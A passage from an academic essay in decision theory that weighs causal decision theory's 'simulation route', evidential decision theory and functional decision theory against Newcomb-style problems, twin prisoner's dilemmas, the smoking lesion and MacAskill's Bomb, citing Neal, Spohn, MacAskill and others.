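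This failure occurs even though the Predictor actually runs a copy of the agent and all four conditions for the simulation route hold. So a causal reasoner who fully accounts for the chance that she is simulated can still be unable to settle on the best policy if the simulation shares her randomness.

### A belief about one's location, or a way to reach a verdict

A causal reasoner can therefore have credences that support the best policy for continuous dependence and independent randomness. Whether she should have them is a separate question. Cooper and colleagues write that they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just a method for producing such policies, so it is fair to ask what Dorothea would be believing if she assigned probability 5/6 to being Theodora.

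Dorothea has plenty of evidence against this belief, since she knows which drug she took and which name she answers to. Cooper and colleagues leave such observations out of their main model, partly because limiting a reasoner's self-locating beliefs to parties who see what she sees can keep CDT from the ex ante optimal policy, as it does with the twins in differently coloured shoes. That is a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. They also don't want to assume in advance how the dependence comes about, which is sensible if she doesn't know whether anyone is simulating her but doesn't help a reasoner who knows that nobody is.

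People who study self-locating beliefs usually take them to be about something narrower. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define a "center" as a person at a time in a world, and ask how probable it is, given your evidence, that you occupy a particular one. Theodora on her first awakening is a center, but Dorothea's evidence rules out that she occupies it. Neither FairBot's search through strings of symbols nor a table of how often people of a certain height take one box is a center, because neither is a person.

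Adlam (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Against Self-Location*. In what she calls pure self-locating uncertainty, all the facts about the world are settled and one is unsure only which person in it one is. She argues that this is possible only among observers whose experiences are exactly alike. In her example, someone makes two copies of a woman and dyes one's hair blue and the other's green. Before they see their hair, neither copy knows which she is. If one of the dyes stings, the copy with sore eyes can identify herself by them, and she is left with an ordinary uncertainty about which dye stings. Dorothea can identify herself far more easily and has no remaining uncertainty.

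The credences also don't behave like estimates of a fact. In the table above, Dorothea's credence that she is someone other than herself ranges from 2/3 to 200/201 depending on the method, although every method describes the same two women and none is more correct than the others. If she were wondering whether she was really Theodora, it would matter which number was right. Here the number affects only the size of a gain whose sign the dependence function has already fixed.

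The twins example has another problem, because both sisters are self-interested. If Dorothea really thought she was probably Theodora, she would care about Theodora's prison sentence, and Theodora, like Dorothea, does better by defecting. The calculation leads to cooperation only if Dorothea still cares about Dorothea's payoff while supposing that she is Theodora. That assumption is at least arguable for a simulation, which has no later life of its own to care about.

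Cooper and colleagues' functional principle is supposed to answer these objections by making identity depend on what a thing does, not what it sees, but it leaves open how much the thing must do. If it only has to match the reasoner's choice on one question, the table of heights qualifies to the extent it is accurate. For a chooser facing the category Predictor with a reliability of 0.77, one-boxing would be worth (0.54 × $1,000,000 − $1,000)/2 = $269,500 under GGT. Neal, however, holds that a causal reasoner who knows how that Predictor works should expect to lose $1,000 by one-boxing.

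The extension also covers the smoking lesion, because the parties in Cooper and colleagues' model can be any parts of the environment that the agent thinks depend on her policy, whether or not they are agents. Suppose Susan's decision about smoking is evidence about whether she has the lesion, with d = 0.8, and she values smoking at 2 and avoiding cancer at 3. GGT gives her credence 1/2 in being the thing that determines whether she gets cancer, which makes abstaining better than smoking by (0.8 × 3 − 2)/2 = 0.2. Many causal theorists hold their view largely because it tells Susan to smoke. One could exclude the lesion by requiring partners to work in a similar way to the agent, since a lesion doesn't deliberate. But a table of heights doesn't deliberate either, and FairBot only checks proofs, so the stricter principle would exclude most of the partners that the extension was meant to reach.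 It would keep twins and perhaps civilizations that reason as we do, whose members have their own evidence about who they are.

It seems best, then, to regard the extended credences as a device for translating the evidential value of an act into causal terms. Cooper and colleagues' theorems establish when the translation is possible. A causal theorist who thinks that defecting against a twin is correct has no reason to adopt these credences, and someone who already accepts the evidential verdict doesn't need them.

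Adlam would doubt that even the original simulation route has a better basis. She argues that when someone bets on which of several identical observers she is, the probabilities she uses only encode her aims, such as whether she wants most of the observers to win or wants the largest total winnings. In her view, no such probabilities are rationally required. If she is right, a reasoner whose partner certainly simulates her may choose either 1/2 or 1/10 as her credence that she is the simulation without making a mistake, and with the payoffs of the running example she cooperates in one case and defects in the other. The two kinds of credence still differ because a simulated reasoner exists, has the same evidence as the real one, and causes the partner's act. Only Theodora causes her own act, so Dorothea can't be anyone who causes it.

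## Whether the partner's method should change the decision

Without such extended beliefs, a causal reasoner has to treat equally reliable partners differently depending on how they work. Suppose she plays the running example against two partners that each match her choice 95% of the time, whatever she chooses. The simulating partner runs her deliberation once and copies the result, but 5% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. The statistical partner relies on data about people like her and never represents her reasoning.

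If she is the simulation, cooperating raises the simulating partner's probability of cooperating from 0.05 to 0.95. With a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, cooperating is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.35.

Cooperating with the statistical partner is worth −2 to her. An evidential reasoner who uses only the correlation calculates a value of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = +0.70 in both cases.

A causal reasoner who doesn't know which kind of partner she faces must estimate the chance that it simulates her. A thirder should cooperate if she is more than 74% sure that it does, and a halfer if she is more than 85% sure. The reasoner therefore has reason to investigate the partner's method, even though what she learns won't change how often the partner matches her choice.

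### The charge of arbitrariness

Against either partner, people who cooperate average 2.85 and people who defect average 2.15. Someone who follows the simulation route cooperates with the simulating partner and defects against the statistical one, so she averages 2.85 with the first and 2.15 with the second. Her only reason for treating them differently is a process inside the partner that she never observes. To a critic, this looks like an arbitrary reason to give up 0.70.

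The critic can add that the simulation route leads to the right choice for the wrong reason. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't mention how the Predictor works, and people who take one box are usually persuaded by its record of accurate predictions. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) remarks that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the Predictor runs a simulation or uses some other method. The paper criticises a different theory, but the remark applies equally well to the simulation route.

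A partner can simulate someone without predicting her well. Suppose the simulation is detailed enough that neither instance can tell which one she is, but her choice depends so much on chance events in her brain that the two instances agree only half the time. A partner who copies the simulation's choice then predicts her no better than a coin toss. If she reasons causally, she still values cooperating at +0.5, as she would if the two always agreed. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, Neal's figure for one-boxing is $499,500 at every value of R. The simulation route can therefore recommend cooperating with an unreliable partner who simulates her and defecting against a reliable one who doesn't.

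This doesn't show that the reason is bad. An evidential reasoner who can't rule out being the simulation also has reason to one-box with an unreliable simulator. Neal calculates that one-boxing is worth $999,000 × R to her, which is positive whenever R is above 0. In the running example, the corresponding value of cooperating is R. A simulated reasoner does determine what the partner does, and both theories take that into account. But the causal argument doesn't depend on the reliability that persuades most one-boxers.

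The simulation route can also make the decision depend on details of the partner's hardware. Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would create two conscious beings when it simulates someone, and whether the answer matters. It would matter to a causal reasoner. If there are two simulated beings, her credence in being one of them is 2/3, but neither can change the result alone, because the computer would treat a disagreement as an error and run the step again. Cooperating would then be worth −2 × 1/3, or about −0.67, compared with +0.5 if there is only one simulated being.

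### The causal reply

Neal replies that a decision should depend on what the reasoner's choice can affect, which the Predictor's method determines. A thermometer and a thermostat dial may agree with a room's temperature equally often. But turning up the dial warms the room, while heating the thermometer with a match doesn't, so it isn't arbitrary to treat the two differently. Similarly, a causal reasoner applies the same rule to both partners and gets different answers because the facts differ.

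Neal argues that Alice should defect even though she doesn't know what she and Sue have in common. His argument relies on the "sure-thing" principle, which Shafir and Tversky also emphasise. According to this principle, someone who prefers one option to another in every possible state of the world should also prefer it when she doesn't know which state is actual. The principle doesn't justify defecting against the simulating partner, because the reasoner might herself be the simulation, and in that case cooperating is better.

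In 2010 the philosopher John Pollock applied the principle to a predictor who uses a gene. One variant inclines people to take one box and the other inclines them to take two, and the chooser can pay $500 to find out which she has. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes once she knows her variant, whichever it is, so he concluded that she should skip the test, keep the $500 and take both boxes. He added that if the variants are equally common, a rational and informed chooser will average $501,000, so two-boxers have no reason to envy anyone. Neal accepts the conclusion but not this last step, because if rational two-boxers expect $501,000 instead of about $1,000, their choice is no longer evidence about the box, and they don't face Newcomb's problem.

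Neal also explains why one-boxing seems so obviously right when the Predictor is almost never wrong. He thinks only simulation could make anyone that accurate, and CDT recommends one-boxing against a simulator. If he is right, the intuition is no evidence for EDT. He suspects that one-boxers who face a less reliable Predictor engage in what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, acting as if their choice could influence something they know it can't.

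A causal theorist can say that the intuition in favour of cooperating is really about simulation only if very accurate prediction requires simulation, and Neal argues that it does only for human choosers. FairBot can be just as accurate about simple programs without simulating anyone, and a causal reasoner still defects against it. In that case the causal theorist has to say that the intuition is mistaken, as Lewis did about partners who are certain to decide alike.

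The objection that the simulation route gives the wrong reason to one-box is less damaging. It assumes that the right reason is the correlation, which a causal theorist denies. She can accept that most one-boxers have other reasons and still think hers is good.

### A reasoner who knows she is real

Suppose the partner runs one simulation and copies its choice. Before the real reasoner chooses, someone she rightly trusts tells her, "You are not the simulation." Her credence that she is the simulation drops from 1/2 to 0, and the value she assigns to cooperating drops from +0.5 to −2. She now defects, although the announcement changed nothing about the partner, which had already acted.

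Whether the news leaves her better or worse off depends on how the partner deals with the announcement.

The partner may leave the announcement out of the simulation. If the reasoner knows that every real player hears the announcement, the simulated instance can infer from the silence that it is simulated. Cooperating is then worth 3 to it, provided it cares about the real reasoner's payoff. It cooperates, the partner copies it, and the real reasoner defects and gets 5. She would therefore give up some of her payoff to hear the announcement. Neal describes a similar case in which the simulation notices flaws in its surroundings. He concludes that the simulated person should one-box and the real one should two-box, and that the Predictor will then not be very accurate.

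A partner that wants to stay accurate can include the announcement in the simulation. The simulated instance then hears the same announcement, which is false in its case. A reasoner who knows this learns nothing from the announcement, so her credence stays at 1/2, she cooperates, and she gets 3. If she believes it anyway, both instances defect and she gets 2.

The causal reasoner has reason to avoid the news if the partner foresees its effect without simulating it. Suppose each of the two instances can first either learn for free which one it is or pay x not to learn. Only the real reasoner's payment affects her payoff.

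1. If the simulation pays, the partner lets it continue in ignorance and copies its choice.
2. If the simulation asks to hear the truth, the partner stops the simulation. It relies on the general fact that causal reasoners who know they are real defect, and so it defects too.
3. If the reasoner is the simulation, paying and then cooperating gains the real reasoner 3.
4. If she is real, paying costs her x. It also costs her another 2, because she will cooperate in ignorance when she could have defected.

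Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × (2 + x), which is positive if x is less than 1. By the same calculation, she would pay up to $999,000 in Newcomb's problem to avoid learning that she is real.

A causal decision theorist can defend choosing not to know. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well, as long as having it doesn't change how others act. But here the partner defects against reasoners who choose to know. Similarly, people sometimes refuse to read a confidential file because others would treat them differently if they had read it.

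The evidential reasoner has no need to pay. If the partner foresees what she will do after the announcement with 95% reliability, cooperating is still worth +0.70 to her even when she knows she is real. But she would pay to avoid learning what the partner had already done, just as she had reason not to run the weak Predictor's program. Each theory can make ignorance valuable, so the announcement isn't a decisive objection to the simulation route. It does show that the route depends little on the partner's reliability, since the announcement can remove the reason to cooperate without changing that reliability.

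### Choosing something that lies behind both acts

Cooperation with partners who don't simulate the reasoner has to be justified some other way. EDT justifies it by counting the correlation between their choices, whatever its source, which is also why critics say it gives the wrong advice about the smoking lesion. Several philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked for a theory that recommends one-boxing without treating every correlation as a reason to act. According to Cooper and colleagues, these proposals all have the agent choose something that lies behind both her act and the prediction, so she influences both. On the simulation route, she influences only one of them, depending on whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she influences both, one-boxing is worth $999,000 to her, twice the $499,500 it is worth on the simulation route.

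Cooper and colleagues place Drescher, who posed the problem of the weak Predictor, in this group. In a 2006 book, he argued that one-boxing is rational even though it doesn't physically cause the money to be in the box. In Cooper and colleagues' rough picture of this kind of argument, the agent determines a fact about what she chooses, much as a calculation determines a sum, and both the act and the prediction reflect that fact.

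In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn, who had defended two-boxing for decades, tries to justify one-boxing within causal decision theory. His reflexive decision models include the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as one of the causes of her actions. He applies them to Newcomb's problem and to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a large reward for intending tonight to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow. In Newcomb's problem, the state of mind that leads the agent to one-box can also cause the Predictor to fill the box, so Spohn can count the million as an effect of her decision.

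Spohn holds that deliberation reveals a view that was already latent in the person. Neal objects that this puts the decision before the prediction, even if she hasn't yet thought about the question when the Predictor examines her. He thinks this contradicts the ordinary idea that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. The objection is stronger for people who change their minds than for a program whose code already determines its output. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

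Spohn's approach seems to suit partners who examine the reasoner or read her code, because her state of mind influences them. It is harder to apply to a twin or a distant civilization, because nothing in her mind influences what they do. Her decision would have to lie in her genes or in the conditions that produced intelligent life, and it is doubtful that she can decide those.

### Functional decision theory

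The most widely discussed theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a decision is the output of a mathematical function, and that the agent should ask which output would have the best results. Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that if one of several processes implementing the same function had given a different result, the others would have too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. FDT weighs each possible state of the world by the probability that it would hold if the agent's algorithm output a given act.

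If a reasoner's twin runs the same decision function as she does, either both cooperate and she gets 3, or both defect and she gets 2. She should therefore cooperate, even though she knows which twin she is. She has a similar reason to cooperate with FairBot, because its proof is about her function and would not exist if the function's output were different. But she needn't give up smoking to avoid the lesion, because the lesion doesn't compute anything that depends on her function.

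When the Predictor does simulate the chooser, Neal considers FDT unnecessary, because CDT already recommends one-boxing. He allows that FDT might have an advantage if there are simulations too accurate to count as statistical prediction but not detailed enough to be conscious. A causal reasoner would know she wasn't one of these simulations and would two-box, whereas a functional reasoner would one-box because the simulation runs her function.

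### Where to draw the line

MacAskill mainly objects that FDT doesn't clearly distinguish a partner who computes the reasoner's function from one who tracks something correlated with it. The Predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Or it might paint the transparent box in the chooser's favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it behind. Neither Predictor runs anything like the chooser's algorithm. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so on the most natural reading FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

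He adds that any line between the two kinds of partner would be implausibly sharp. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, causes both a tendency to one-box and the presence of money in the box. FDT then recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead examines the condition, works out what the chooser will do, and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, though the same condition still causes both the choice and the money. Some agents fall between these cases because they only partly understand what they are doing, and a tiny change in one of them would reverse the recommendation.

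EDT also reverses its recommendation at some point, but there the two acts are equally good, so choosing the wrong one near that point loses little. Under FDT, the value of cooperating in the running example could jump from −2 to +1. A defender of FDT could avoid the jump by letting the reasoner be unsure whether the partner's act depends on her function. If her credence that it does is g, cooperating is worth 3g − 2, which rises smoothly with g and is positive when g is above 2/3. The simulation route can avoid a jump in the same way, because a reasoner can gradually become surer that a detailed model of her amounts to an instance of her.

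MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact for such a credence to be about. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, and different algorithms if it means "minus". The foreign calculator is physically the same either way, so whether the two share an algorithm depends on how people read the display. He concludes that whether a partner runs the reasoner's function may also be a matter of interpretation.

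He says the best reply would be a good account of when two physical processes perform the same computation. But most existing accounts imply that every process performs very many computations. If some part of the economy matched the reasoner's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. The simulation route is less exposed to this difficulty because it requires an ordinary causal path from the simulation's output to the partner's act, however anyone labels the output. But its defender still has to show that the simulation is an instance of the reasoner, and a functionalist would need the same unfinished theory of computation to do so.

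Defenders of FDT have several other replies to the example of the Scots and the English.

- **The prediction may depend on the function even though the Predictor doesn't run it.** Neal considers a version of this idea for a Predictor who uses categories. If the people on whom the Predictor practised shared the chooser's function, she could imagine them choosing differently along with her. He finds this rather extravagant. It would also help her only if enough of them shared it to change the prediction for her category. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the account of such counterfactuals an open problem, and MacAskill argues that until someone solves it, FDT is more of a promissory note than a theory.
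- **FDT can accept two-boxing in these cases.** The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested this to MacAskill. It gives a clear answer, but FDT then also treats equally reliable predictors differently because of their methods. MacAskill thinks that it loses much of its motivation as a result, and Neal points out that two-boxers would be as poor under FDT as under CDT.
- **Such problems may be unfair tests.** A defender quoted in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* notes that for any decision theory one can invent a world that punishes its followers, and claims only that FDT does best on "fair" problems. A partner who rewards Scots may seem unfair in this sense, since it responds to nationality and not to how anyone decides. But nationality matters to this partner only because it predicts decisions, so it isn't obvious that the problem is unfair.

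The disagreement also extends to a case where the predictor does run a simulation. In MacAskill's "Bomb", a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions simulated the person, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the person would take the right one. The predictor left a note saying that she did predict this. FDT recommends the left box, because if the person's function had output "left", the simulation would have taken the left box and there would be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the person can see the bomb.

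The simulation route gives a less definite answer, provided that the simulated person sees the same bomb and note. Someone who expects to take the right box would see the bomb and note whether she was real or simulated, so she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and won't risk her life to save $100. Someone who expects to take the left box would almost never see them if she were real, so she should be nearly certain that she is simulated, in which case taking the left box saves the real person $100. Either expectation leads her to take the box she expected to take, so a causal reasoner could settle on either. If the predictor used a proof instead of a simulation, she would take the right box.

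*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over such recommendations as an impasse and proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. This proposal fits partners who read the reasoner's code, since even CDT recommends submitting a program that cooperates with FairBot. It fits a twin or a distant civilization less well, because they can't observe any commitment she makes.

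The table compares the theories' recommendations for the payoffs in the running example. It assumes that the partner matches the reasoner's choice more than five times in six, that the reasoner doesn't yet know what the partner has done, and that she would care about the real reasoner's payoff if she were a simulation.

| Partner | Plain CDT | CDT with the simulation route | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
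| Simulating predictor | Defect | Cooperate, if her credence in being the simulation is above 2/5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Proof-based predictor | Defect | Defect; contested if the proof copies out her deliberation | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Common-origin partner | Defect | Defect | Contested: cooperate if they share a way of deliberating, defect if they share only inclinations she can notice | Contested: cooperate if the partner runs her decision function, but nobody has settled what counts as running it |
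| Distant civilization | Defect | Contested: cooperate only if enough civilizations simulate others and reward cooperation | Contested: cooperate if the correlation is as strong as assumed, which nobody has measured | Contested: cooperate if enough civilizations run her decision function |
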